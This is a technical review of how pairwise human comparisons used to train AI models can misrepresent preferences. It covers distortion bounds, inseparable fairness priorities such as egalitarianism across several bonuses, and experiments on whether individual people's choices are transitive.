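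The proof constructs a group of raters whose comparisons don't show which proposal has the highest average utility. With s = 4.6, suppose 19% of raters value one special proposal at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special proposal at 0 and every other proposal at 0.1. When the special proposal is compared with any other, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 39% of the time, which averages out at 50%. Every other pair is also split 50–50. The special proposal has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others 0.08, but since every pair is evenly split, a method can only guess which proposal is special.

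This happens because the logistic function flattens out. A utility gap of 0.1 raises the probability of choosing the better option from 50% to 61%, but a gap ten times as large raises it only to 99%. The comparisons therefore understate strong preferences.

Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of exactly D. The policy it looks for must win at least half the time against any other, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve between straight lines, which converts this win rate into a minimum average utility. Reward-based training does worse:

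| | No limit on drift from the earlier model | Drift limited |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |
| Nash-based training | D | D |
| Reward-based training, including DPO | Above D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with s |

When s is 4.6, D² is about 5.5. These figures for reward-based training apply when developers draw the two answers in a pair independently. If they don't, and drift is limited, reward-based training has unbounded distortion.

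Limiting drift makes reward-based training worse because the scores may be least accurate where the assistant has a real choice. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' construction for the bonus case, raters have these utilities:

| | Equal | Need | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of raters | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4% of raters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Suppose the assistant's earlier version almost never proposed the equal split, and the limit on drift keeps the assistant from starting to. In practice, it must choose between the need split and the effort split. With s = 4.6, 69% of raters would choose need over effort. But if nearly every record compares one of these with the equal split, the reward model's scores depend on those comparisons instead. The effort split beats the equal split 4.9% of the time and the need split beats it 4.4% of the time, so the reward model scores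 effort higher, which has about a fifth of the average utility. Nash-based training uses the direct comparison between need and effort, so it moves towards need.

This example works only if raters spend most of their time judging an answer that the assistant rarely gives. In practice, as with InstructGPT, raters usually judge the model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of reward-based training can be when raters compare answers in the proportions in which the earlier model produces them.

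Distortion also doesn't measure how evenly utility is shared. A split that half the raters value at 1 and half at 0 counts the same as a split that everyone values at 0.5. Gölz and colleagues name fairness as an open question for their approach.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) assumes that the assistant knows which groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or a gender, and can answer different users differently. Its algorithm achieves the bound D within every named group at once, even when the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the limit on drift allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

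They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash-based training on the whole population, and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Nash-based training, which has the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole, therefore did worse than random choice for the worst-off group. The simulated raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theory gives no guarantee in that setting. Their method still did better than Nash-based training when the researchers added random errors.

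### When standard training respects majorities

Xiao and colleagues defend standard reward training against the criticism that it can fail to rank first a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by a majority. When 60% of raters ranked the splits equal, need, effort and 40% ranked them need, effort, equal, the equal split was the Condorcet winner, but the reward model put the need split first. They point out that developers often pay only one rater to judge each pair. Each answer then always or never beats another, so its Borda count depends only on how many answers it beat, and an answer that won all its comparisons must come first. They prove that standard training always finds such a winner, and that it recovers the full ranking whenever the recorded choices form one.

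However, the "majority" for each pair here is one rater's choice. If a different randomly chosen rater from the 60/40 group judges each pair, the equal split wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and the need split wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases the records form a cycle, although every rater is consistent and the whole group has a clear majority ranking. The theorem shows that training is faithful to the recorded choices, but those choices may not match what most raters think.

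Xiao and colleagues call the property "largely incidental", a result of limited budgets. For projects with several raters per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair before training. The scores then rank answers by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), so any Condorcet winner comes first. With enough raters, this method would choose the equal split in the 60/40 group.

A drawback of the Copeland rule is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The rule would choose the equal split in both of the cases with identical rankings, including case 1, where the equal split's average utility is 0.60 and the need split's is 0.94. Developers have to choose between respecting majorities and maximising average utility when the two conflict.

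### What anonymous comparisons cannot identify

Anonymous comparisons can also hide how opinions are distributed among raters. In a polarised group, half the raters rank the splits equal, need, effort, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. In a scattered group, all six possible rankings are equally common. Suppose every rater in both groups values their first choice at 1, second at 0.5 and third at 0.

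| | Polarised group | Scattered group |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in every pair | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Average utility of every split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raters who put need first | 0% | 33% |
| Raters who put need last | 0% | 33% |

If each rater makes one comparison, the two groups produce the same data. But someone who wants to avoid giving any rater their worst outcome should choose the need split for the polarised group, because nobody there ranks it last. In the scattered group, each split is the worst outcome for a third of the raters, so this aim gives no reason to prefer one over another.

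Asking each rater to rank all three splits would show the difference. Asking only for their favourite would also show it, since nobody in the polarised group would name the need split. More generally, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that, under certain assumptions about raters' utilities, best-of-three questions reveal almost everything about the types of rater in a population.

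Two pairwise comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish the polarised group from the scattered group if developers record which comparisons came from the same person. In the polarised group, everyone who chooses equal over need also chooses need over effort. In the scattered group, only a third of those who choose equal over need do so. Raheja and Pochhi's survey states that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify types of rater, which is too strong when developers keep this record.

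*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, each answer has a list of features, and a rater's utility is a weighted sum of them, with weights that differ between raters. For the bonus, the features might be the amount each worker receives and whether the manager must ask about private circumstances. One comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but it can't identify the second moment of the weights, which describes how they vary and occur together across raters. Any aim that depends on how unequally raters fare needs that information.

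The claim about average utility is consistent with Gölz and colleagues' proof that one comparison per user can't guarantee the best average, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues allow any pattern of utilities across answers, while Ge and colleagues require utilities to be a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues' more optimistic result therefore holds only to the extent that a weighted sum describes how people judge.

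In Ge and colleagues' model, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, as is a single graded comparison, in which the rater also reports how strong the preference is. Projects that collect graded answers but reduce them to wins and losses, as Anthropic's early work did, may therefore be discarding information that could support aims that take inequality into account.

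Even a 50–50 result on a single pair is ambiguous. Half the raters may firmly favour the equal split and half the need split, or every rater may be undecided and pick one only because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no statistical method can separate lasting differences between raters from forced answers like these using only anonymous two-way choices. Asking the same people again would help here, because raters with firm views would repeat their answers and undecided raters would change theirs about half the time. An option to answer "neither" or "I can't decide" would reveal the difference more directly.

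## Mathematical results on fairness across many decisions

Recording which comparisons came from the same rater helps developers separate people who disagree, but it doesn't help when a single rater has an inseparable aim, meaning one that concerns how several decisions turn out together. Flanigan and Si prove that questions about one decision at a time can fail to reveal such aims, however many the rater answers.

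### Rules, priorities and backgrounds

The theory starts from decision rules instead of single answers. A decision rule F assigns one permitted output to every possible input. "Always give the bonus to Dana" is a simple decision rule.

A priority is a ranking of all the rules from best to worst, which a utility function u(F) can describe. One person may hold several priorities. In the trolley problem, where someone must choose which of two groups to save from a runaway trolley, a person might want the rule to save the larger group, to save family members and to spread the harm evenly across social groups. The priorities have weights that add up to 1, and the overall value of a rule is the weighted sum of its utilities. Flanigan and Si use this total to measure regret, the value lost when a learner picks a rule other than the one with the highest total. They don't claim that people always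 prefer the rule with the highest total.

Raters see only one input x and two outputs, y and y′. To link this question to the priorities, take any rule F, keep its decisions for all other inputs, and change only its decision at x. F is then the background rule, and the projection gap is the difference that the choice at x makes to a priority:

gap = u(F with y at x) − u(F with y′ at x)

A positive gap is a reason to choose y, and a negative gap is a reason to choose y′. A priority is perfectly separable if the gap is the same for every background rule. It is inseparable if the gap is positive for some background rules and negative for others. It is perfectly inseparable if, for a fixed amount δ, the gap is +δ for exactly half of the background rules and −δ for the other half.

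The question doesn't mention the background, so the rater has to combine the gaps into one figure. Flanigan and Si assume that raters treat all backgrounds alike and that, if every gap is the same, the combined figure equals that gap. The average and the maximum both meet these conditions. The rater combines the gaps for each priority, then adds up the weighted evidence for y and, separately, for y′. If κ is the first total minus the second, the rater chooses y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−sκ)), where s again sets how reliably choices follow the rater's values.

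### Two workers and two bonuses

The simplest case has two people and two goods of equal value. Suppose the manager has one bonus to give in spring and another in autumn. Each bonus must go entirely to Dana or entirely to Luis, so only four rules are possible. The utility of egalitarianism here is twice the worse-off worker's share of the bonuses.

| Rule | Spring bonus | Autumn bonus | Worse-off worker's share | Egalitarian utility |
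|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | Dana | Dana | 0 | 0 |
| DL | Dana | Luis | 1/2 | 1 |
| LD | Luis | Dana | 1/2 | 1 |
| LL | Luis | Luis | 0 | 0 |

An egalitarian rater is now asked who should get the spring bonus. If Luis gets the autumn bonus, choosing Dana produces DL instead of LL, a gap of +1 in her favour. If Dana gets the autumn bonus, choosing her for spring too produces DD instead of LD, a gap of −1. Two of the four background rules give the autumn bonus to Luis and two give it to Dana, so the gaps are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Choosing Luis gives the same set of gaps. A rater who treats all backgrounds alike therefore has equally strong reasons for each answer. The same is true for the autumn bonus.

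The result is not limited to two bonuses. With twelve equal monthly bonuses, choosing Dana in January helps the worse-off worker if Dana gets five or fewer of the other eleven, and choosing Luis helps if Dana gets six or more. Each case covers half of the 2,048 possible patterns for those eleven bonuses. With an odd number of bonuses, some gaps are zero, which doesn't meet the definition of perfect inseparability, but the evidence still cancels because the gaps favouring Dana match those favouring Luis in number and size.

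Flanigan and Si prove a weaker result for larger groups. If there are at least three people, and every pairing of people and every good has some chance of coming up, egalitarianism is inseparable in every comparison. The proof uses two backgrounds for a choice between Dana and Luis. In one, Dana gets nothing elsewhere and everyone else gets something, so she is the worst off and should get the bonus under egalitarianism. In the other, the same is true of Luis. The gaps therefore have opposite signs, but they need not balance exactly.

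Proportionality can also be perfectly inseparable. Its utility is the negative sum of squared differences between actual and target shares. If Dana and Luis should each receive half, DL and LD score 0 while DD and LL score −0.5, so the gaps balance as before.

For equal treatment, suppose a third worker, Amira, matches Dana in everything relevant but belongs to a different ethnic group. The choice is between Dana and Luis in spring and between Amira and Luis in autumn. A rule treats the two women equally if both win or both lose. Choosing Dana in spring therefore treats them equally if Amira wins in autumn and unequally if Luis does. Again, two of the four possible rules support each answer.

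### Why scores require separable priorities

Flanigan and Si prove that scoring each answer separately is equivalent to assuming that all of a rater's priorities are perfectly separable and that the rater is never undecided.

Given a set of scores, the proof defines the utility of a rule as the sum of the scores of all its decisions. Changing the decision at x from y′ to y then changes the total by r(x, y) − r(x, y′), whatever the rule does elsewhere, so this single priority is perfectly separable. For the converse, the proof starts with a rater whose priorities are all perfectly separable and any background rule. The score of y at x is the weighted utility of that rule after its output at x has been changed to y. The choice of background rule doesn't affect the gaps between these scores. In both directions, the scores and the priorities lead to the same predicted choices and the same recommended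 rule. This holds for the Bradley-Terry model and for similar models that replace the logistic function with a different curve.

The four rules show that a sum of scores can't represent egalitarianism. If a rule's value is the sum of its decisions' scores, DD and LL together must be worth as much as DL and LD together, because both pairs contain the same four decisions. But for an egalitarian, the first pair is worth 0 and the second is worth 2. A developer wouldn't discover this mismatch by asking about one bonus at a time.

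### A priority that leaves no trace

The central theorem concerns a rater who has a perfectly inseparable priority alongside others. Removing that priority and scaling up the remaining weights to sum to 1 produces a rater who gives each answer with the same probability as the original, provided that the two raters can have different values of s.

For example, suppose a rater is Dana's cousin and puts a weight of 0.9 on egalitarianism and 0.1 on favouring family, measured here as the share of bonuses that goes to Dana. In each question, egalitarianism contributes nothing to κ, and family contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 towards Dana. With s = 20, the cousin chooses Dana 73% of the time. A second rater who cares only about family has κ = 0.5 and, with s = 2, also chooses Dana 73% of the time. The two raters are therefore indistinguishable from their answers to single-bonus questions, however many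 they answer.

A reward model trained on the cousin's answers therefore learns only the preference for family. It predicts the percentages perfectly, so a developer wouldn't see the poor fit that a cycle produces. But the recommended rule is far from what the cousin wants:

| Rule | Egalitarian utility | Family utility | Overall value to the cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| DL or LD | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
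| LL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted scores are higher for Dana both times, so the learner recommends giving her both bonuses (DD). This loses 0.85 of the 0.95 that the cousin could have had. As the weight on egalitarianism approaches 1, the loss approaches that of the worst possible rule. The penalty for drifting from the earlier model would make the outcome less extreme. If the assistant started with even odds and the penalty had a strength of 1, it would give Dana each bonus 73% of the time, and both bonuses in 53% of years.

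A corollary extends the result to every possible learner. For any weight on egalitarianism that is at least 0 and less than 1, some rater with that weight would produce the same data. A general pairwise model can't recover the weight either, since it would learn from the same 73%.

The theorem relies on s being unknown. If developers could measure s separately, a weak preference from a very reliable rater would suggest that most of the weight lies on something the questions don't capture. They still wouldn't know what that was, because a rater who wants proportional shares of one half each would answer the same way as an egalitarian.

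Letting raters say they are undecided may not reveal the priority. An egalitarian who averages over backgrounds finds no net evidence for either answer, which Flanigan and Si classify as indifference. The developer might then conclude that the rater doesn't care who gets the bonus.

### Answers that point the wrong way

Inseparable priorities that don't balance exactly do affect the answers, but a learner can infer the wrong priorities from those answers. Suppose a rater's only priority is proportionality, with a target of 55% of the bonuses for Dana and 45% for Luis.

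| Rule | Dana's share | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 100% | −0.405 |
| DL or LD | 50% | −0.005 |
| LL | 0% | −0.605 |

With only two bonuses, one each is the closest the office can get to the target. In the spring question, choosing Dana has a gap of +0.6 if Luis gets the autumn bonus and −0.4 if Dana does. The average is +0.1 in Dana's favour, and the autumn question gives the same result, so the rater leans towards Dana both times. A reward model can fit these answers exactly by scoring Dana higher, and the best rule under those scores is DD.

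The learner has turned a target of 55% into a rule that gives Dana everything. With a target of 45%, it would give everything to Luis.

Flanigan and Si note that inseparable priorities can also mask or reverse the effect of separable ones, and can even produce cycles. Whether a cycle can appear depends on how the rater combines backgrounds. The average gap between two answers is the average utility with one minus the average utility with the other, so for a rater who averages, these average utilities work as scores and no cycle is possible. A rater who goes by the largest possible gap in each direction can produce one. Suppose a priority gives these utilities to the original three splits, depending on the background:

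| | Equal | Need | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Background 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Background 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The equal split beats the need split by as much as 2, while the need split beats the equal split by at most 1, so this rater leans towards the equal split. By the same comparison, the rater leans towards need over effort and effort over equal, which completes a cycle. A rater who averages would be indifferent between all three. A dataset without cycles is therefore weak evidence that raters' priorities are separable.

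### Which backgrounds the rater has in mind

The cancellation depends on the rater giving equal weight to every background rule, including one that gives Luis every bonus, but real raters probably have some idea of what usually happens.

Suppose Dana's cousin thinks there is an 80% chance that Dana will get the other bonus. Egalitarianism then favours Luis by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After weighting, this becomes 0.54, compared with 0.05 in Dana's favour from family ties, so the cousin now usually chooses Luis. Egalitarianism does affect the comparisons, but a reward model fitted to them represents this as a preference for Luis and recommends LL. The cousin values that rule at 0, compared with 0.10 for DD.

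The fitted scores can recommend one of the best rules if the rater's expectations differ between the questions. A rater who expects the workers to take turns might choose Dana in spring, assuming that Luis will get the autumn bonus, and choose Luis in autumn. The scores would then recommend DL, one of the two best rules. This result depends on an assumption the rater never reported, and another rater might assume the opposite order. Dropping the symmetry assumption therefore weakens the claim that egalitarianism leaves no trace, but doesn't ensure that a score represents egalitarianism correctly.

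### Stating past decisions in the question

Developers could remove some of the uncertainty by including the history in the prompt. If the prompt includes the fact that Luis received the spring bonus, giving Dana the autumn bonus produces LD and giving it to Luis produces LL. With the history fixed, an egalitarian has a clear reason to choose Dana, and a score can represent that preference.

This solves the two-bonus case. The cousin slightly prefers Dana in spring, when there is no history, and in autumn strongly prefers whichever worker missed out. An assistant that follows the fitted scores gives the spring bonus to Dana and the autumn bonus to Luis, which has the highest possible value to the cousin.

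Research on sequential decisions supports the general approach. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) describe fairness as often "non-Markovian", meaning that judging it requires the history as well as the current situation and action. They show how adding a memory of that history to the description of the situation can turn such a problem into an ordinary Markovian one. The memory need not hold every detail. In one example, a decision-maker hands out 24 doughnuts to three children and aims to give each child the same number, so a running tally for each child is enough. There are 2,925 possible tallies, compared with about 282 billion possible orders of handing out all 24 doughnuts.

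For some raters, the prompt must record when each allocation was made as well as the totals. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then does the same for country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country receives 40,000 under either plan, but the second looks fairer to someone who checks every month.

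*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) argues that remembering all past benefits can become computationally infeasible over long histories, and proposes giving older benefits less weight. This makes the problem more manageable but can change which decisions count as fair. If Luis missed out on a bonus five years ago, a rater may think the office still owes him, but the missed bonus would have little effect in a discounted record.

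A list of past bonuses also wouldn't show that Luis will retire in the summer, and if he will, an even outcome requires giving him the spring bonus. Equal treatment raises a similar problem, because the case a rater wants to compare with Dana's may not have arisen yet. An assistant that answers each manager in a separate conversation may have none of the relevant history.

### Comparing whole rules

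Another option is to ask raters to compare whole rules, such as "one bonus each" and "both bonuses to Dana". Dana's cousin values these at 0.95 and 0.10, so with s = 20 the cousin would choose one bonus each almost every time. This single comparison shows a preference that no number of questions about separate bonuses could show. The limitation therefore comes from asking about bonuses separately, not from using pairs. A reward model could also represent the cousin's view if it gave each complete rule a single score.

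However, the number of possible rules grows quickly. Twelve monthly bonuses with two possible recipients allow 4,096 rules, and choosing between three splits each month allows 531,441. Raters could compare only a small sample, and might struggle to picture the consequences of each. Developers would also have to choose which decisions to group together. For the office that might be a year's bonuses, but the choice is less obvious for an assistant that answers millions of unrelated requests.

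No experiment with people has tested Flanigan and Si's theorems. Apart from the proofs, their evidence is recoded interviews and simulations about indecision. A direct test could give the same people questions about single bonuses, questions that include the history, and choices between plans for a whole year. If the theory is right, many people with strongly egalitarian views about the annual plans would show little sign of them in their answers about single bonuses.

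In hiring, group diversity is an inseparable aim because whether a candidate adds to it depends on who else is in the group. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments with 3,509 participants. People were less likely to choose candidates whose gender would increase diversity when selecting one group member than when selecting several. However, Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli report in *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* that choosing several people at once did not increase age diversity. These studies suggest that how many decisions people consider at once can change what they choose, but they didn't measure judgements of fairness or fit scores to the answers.

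### Asking for the priorities directly

Flanigan and Si propose "priority-aware learning", in which the learner identifies a person's priorities before interpreting their comparisons. The person first describes how the rule should and should not behave, and the learner translates the description into utility functions. It then uses the comparisons to estimate the weights. The learner can also collect the person's reason for each answer, add any new priorities that come up, and reinterpret the earlier answers.

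Suppose the rater is a friend of Luis who wants Dana to receive 55% of the bonuses, but also wants Luis to receive as many as possible. In each question, proportionality gives evidence of 0.1 for Dana and friendship gives evidence of 0.5 for Luis. Assume the rater averages over backgrounds and makes no errors. If the rater chooses Dana both times, 0.1 times the weight on proportionality must exceed 0.5 times the weight on friendship. The weights add up to 1, so the weight on proportionality must be above 0.83. For any such weight, the best rule is to give Dana and Luis one bonus each. An ordinary reward model trained on the same two answers would recommend giving both bonuses to Dana.

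Knowing a person's priorities isn't enough when one of them is perfectly inseparable. The learner could know that Dana's cousin is an egalitarian but be unable to learn from single-bonus questions how much weight the cousin gives to equality. Flanigan and Si conclude that such cases need richer questions, which could include the history or compare whole rules.

It is also hard to translate words into utility functions. "Save the larger group" could mean saving it as often as possible, or it could mean that any exception makes a rule unacceptable, and the person may not know which they mean. Flanigan and Si reply that people probably don't have exact utilities in their minds, and that an approximate list of priorities may still represent someone better than a score that excludes inseparable aims from the start. The learner could also keep several translations and ask the person more questions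 when those translations lead to different decisions.

They assume that people mention their most important priorities most readily. But their own review of the psychology literature includes work by Jonathan Haidt and others who argue that people often make moral judgements by quick intuition and supply reasons afterwards. If so, a rater's explanation for choosing Dana may not describe what led to the choice, and the learner would build its list of priorities from reasons that had little to do with the answers.

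## Experiments testing whether people's choices are transitive

A single score can't represent a cycle in one person's preferences. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out how often people have such cycles by asking them to make the same choices repeatedly. Most of these experiments use gambles, because researchers can set the chances and prizes exactly and pay people according to what they choose. Others ask people to share money, which is closer to a judgement of fairness.

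### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that individual people can make choices that run in cycles. His main experiment used five gambles, each with a single prize. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who repeated it for *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), converted the prizes to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
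|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning. Someone who treats that difference as too small to matter will choose the larger prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But e's chance of winning is 4/24 higher than a's, which is hard to ignore, so the same person may choose e over a. These five choices would form a cycle.

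Tversky's general version of this idea is the additive difference model, which Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) set out in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. A person compares two options one feature at a time, adjusts each difference with a function φ, and adds up the results. With two features, the person chooses x over y if

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + φ₂(u₂(x₂) − u₂(y₂)) > 0

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values the person places on each feature. If each φ multiplies the difference by a constant, the left side is a difference between two scores, and no cycle is possible. A cycle becomes possible if, for one of the features, φ shrinks small differences almost to zero but leaves large ones unchanged.

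The same could happen with bonuses. Suppose the total bonus grows slightly if the manager favours Dana, so the options for Dana and Luis are $500 and $500, $530 and $490, or $560 and $480. A rater who ignores a $40 change in the gap between the workers' bonuses will pick the larger total in each neighbouring pair. If the $80 change between the first and last options is enough to bother the rater, they will choose the equal split over the last option, which completes a cycle.

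Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each saw all 10 pairs of gambles 20 times and had to choose one gamble each time, with other questions in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more often, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, almost all the participants in his experiments violated it at least once. But because he had selected people for this tendency, the results don't show how common such violations are.

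### One person with several orders

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that such majorities can form a cycle even if the person's preferences are never circular. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she is teaching. On Mondays the places rank A, B, C by distance, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This is the Condorcet paradox, with days in place of voters. A rater who thinks about privacy one day, need the next, and effort the day after could produce the same pattern when judging the bonus splits.

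They therefore recommend a different test, called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The 200% limit for a group of consistent raters also applies, for the same reason, to one person who switches between orders.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total | Majority cycle | Switching between orders can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First academic | 67% | 67% | 67% | 200% | yes | yes |
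| Second academic | 90% | 90% | 30% | 210% | no | no |

The second academic's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, since she chooses A over C 70% of the time. But if her preferences were always transitive and she made no mistakes, she would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

With only 20 answers per pair, people can exceed the limit by chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of his eight participants exceeded at least one such limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky in 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

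They repeated the experiment with 18 students, without any screening. Each student made 818 choices, covering Tversky's gambles, a set of gambles with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and books. This gave 54 datasets, one for each student and type of gamble. Thirty-six were within every limit and only two were significantly outside, slightly fewer than chance would produce at the 5% level. However, both came from the same student, and each had a probability below 1% of arising by chance. That student may have had circular preferences, or may have made mistakes of a kind the test didn't allow for.

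The experiment also shows why counting cycles is misleading. When the researchers grouped one student's answers on the equal-payout gambles into 20 rounds, 49 of the 200 sets of three choices were cycles, yet the student's percentages were within every limit. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce about 50 cycles, so this student may have had no preference. Someone indifferent between three options will have a majority cycle about a quarter of the time, however often a researcher repeats the questions. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they have no preference, an option that raters for AI preference datasets don't always have.

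### Separating preferences from mistakes

Someone with transitive preferences can still violate the triangle inequality by making mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a person who always prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, but sometimes chooses wrongly. If the mistake rate is 10% on the first two pairs and 30% on the last, the person chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and Z over X 30% of the time. These percentages, which match the second academic's, add up to 210%, above the limit of 200%. A total above the limit, whether from one person or a group, is therefore good evidence of cycles only if mistakes aren't much more common on some pairs than on others.

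The test can also miss cycles. Suppose a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X a third of the time, holds the reverse cycle another third, and ranks the options X, Y, Z the rest of the time. This person chooses X over Y two-thirds of the time, and does the same for Y over Z and X over Z. These rates satisfy the triangle inequality and even strong stochastic transitivity, although the person's preferences are circular two-thirds of the time.

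To estimate how often people answer by mistake, Birnbaum's true-and-error model requires researchers to ask each question twice in the same short session. He assumes that a person's true preference doesn't change within a session, so if the two answers differ, one must be a mistake. If the mistake rate is e, the answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A rater who gives different answers 18% of the time therefore has a mistake rate of 10%.

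For example, suppose two raters compare the equal split with the need split, twice per session over many sessions. Both choose the equal split 70% of the time. One prefers it in 75% of sessions and makes mistakes 10% of the time. The other always prefers it but makes mistakes 30% of the time.

| | Equal both times | Need both times | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference changes, few mistakes | 61% | 21% | 18% |
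| Preference fixed, many mistakes | 49% | 9% | 42% |

A dataset that recorded only the total percentages would make these raters look identical.

The same method can find cycles if researchers ask about all three pairs twice. A rater with a circular preference and a 10% mistake rate would give the same cycle both times in 53% of sessions (0.9⁶). A rater with a transitive order and the same mistake rate would do so in only 0.7% of sessions, because they would have to make the same mistake twice and get the other two pairs right both times. Repeated cycles are therefore much stronger evidence of a circular preference than cycles that appear once.

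### Gambles designed to produce cycles

In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used a mathematical paradox to design gambles that might produce cycles. In one set of three, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each amount equally likely. X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Y, Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

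Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 sets like this and asked about each pair twice. For the set above, 59 people's choices formed a cycle the first time and 60 people's did the second time. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles 25% of the time, and they show that drawing a new transitive order at random for each choice would produce them at most 29.6% of the time. The other sets produced cycles less often, between 4% and 35% of the time.

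For the same set, 26 people gave the same cycle both times, even though the researchers made them rank the three gambles in between. All 26 preferred X to Z, Z to the safe £10, and the safe £10 to X, which is the reverse of the cycle the researchers had designed the gambles to produce.

Birnbaum (2020) applied the true-and-error model to these data in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*. He found convincing evidence of circular preferences in 3 of the 11 sets, all in this opposite direction. He estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of people had such preferences in those sets, and 18% on average across all 11. So people seem to have had circular preferences, but not because they picked the likely winner.

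The model fits badly for the set with the most cycles. It assumes that people's preferences stayed the same between the two rounds, but the ranking task may have changed some. Even so, mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the 26 repeated cycles. At the mistake rates Birnbaum estimated for this set, a person with transitive preferences would repeat this cycle at most about 4% of the time.

These data still couldn't show whether a few people have circular preferences consistently or many people have them occasionally. For his 2021 study, Birnbaum asked 22 people to answer questions of the same design twice in each of 30 sessions, so each person answered every question 60 times. Most participants' answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen changed their true preferences during the study.

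People's answers also tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart. This conflicts with the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test that every answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. The result is good evidence that some people have circular preferences. But Birnbaum's sample was small and he used a design that had already produced cycles, so seven in 22 isn't an estimate of how often such preferences occur in ordinary choices.

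### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues separate preferences from random variation by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster and more consistently when one option seems much better to them. A fast choice therefore suggests a strong preference at that moment, while a slow one suggests the person was nearly indifferent.

Suppose a rater compares the equal split with the need split 20 times and chooses equal 13 times. If those 13 choices were slow and the seven choices of need were fast, the rater may actually prefer need on average. A majority isn't enough for this method. For every time limit, whether one second or ten, the rater must have made at least as many choices of equal within that limit as choices of need. In symbols, for every time t,

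p(equal) × F(t | equal) ≥ p(need) × F(t | need)

Here p is the share of choices that went to each option, and F is the fraction of those choices made by time t. If faster choices reflect stronger preferences, this condition means that preferences of any given strength favour equal at least as often as need, so the average preference must favour equal too. This holds for any pattern of random variation that averages to zero. If the condition fails in both directions, the researchers draw no conclusion about that pair.

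The method was applied to two existing experiments with gambles, one by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) with 60 participants and one by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) with 30. For every loop of options, such as from a to b to c and back to a, the analysis checks whether the person's preferences run in a circle around it. The table gives averages across participants.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
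|---|---|---|
| Share of all loops where the method identifies every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops where the preferences are circular | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all loops with a majority cycle | 21% | 15% |
| Share of majority cycles that the method confirms | 19% | 40% |

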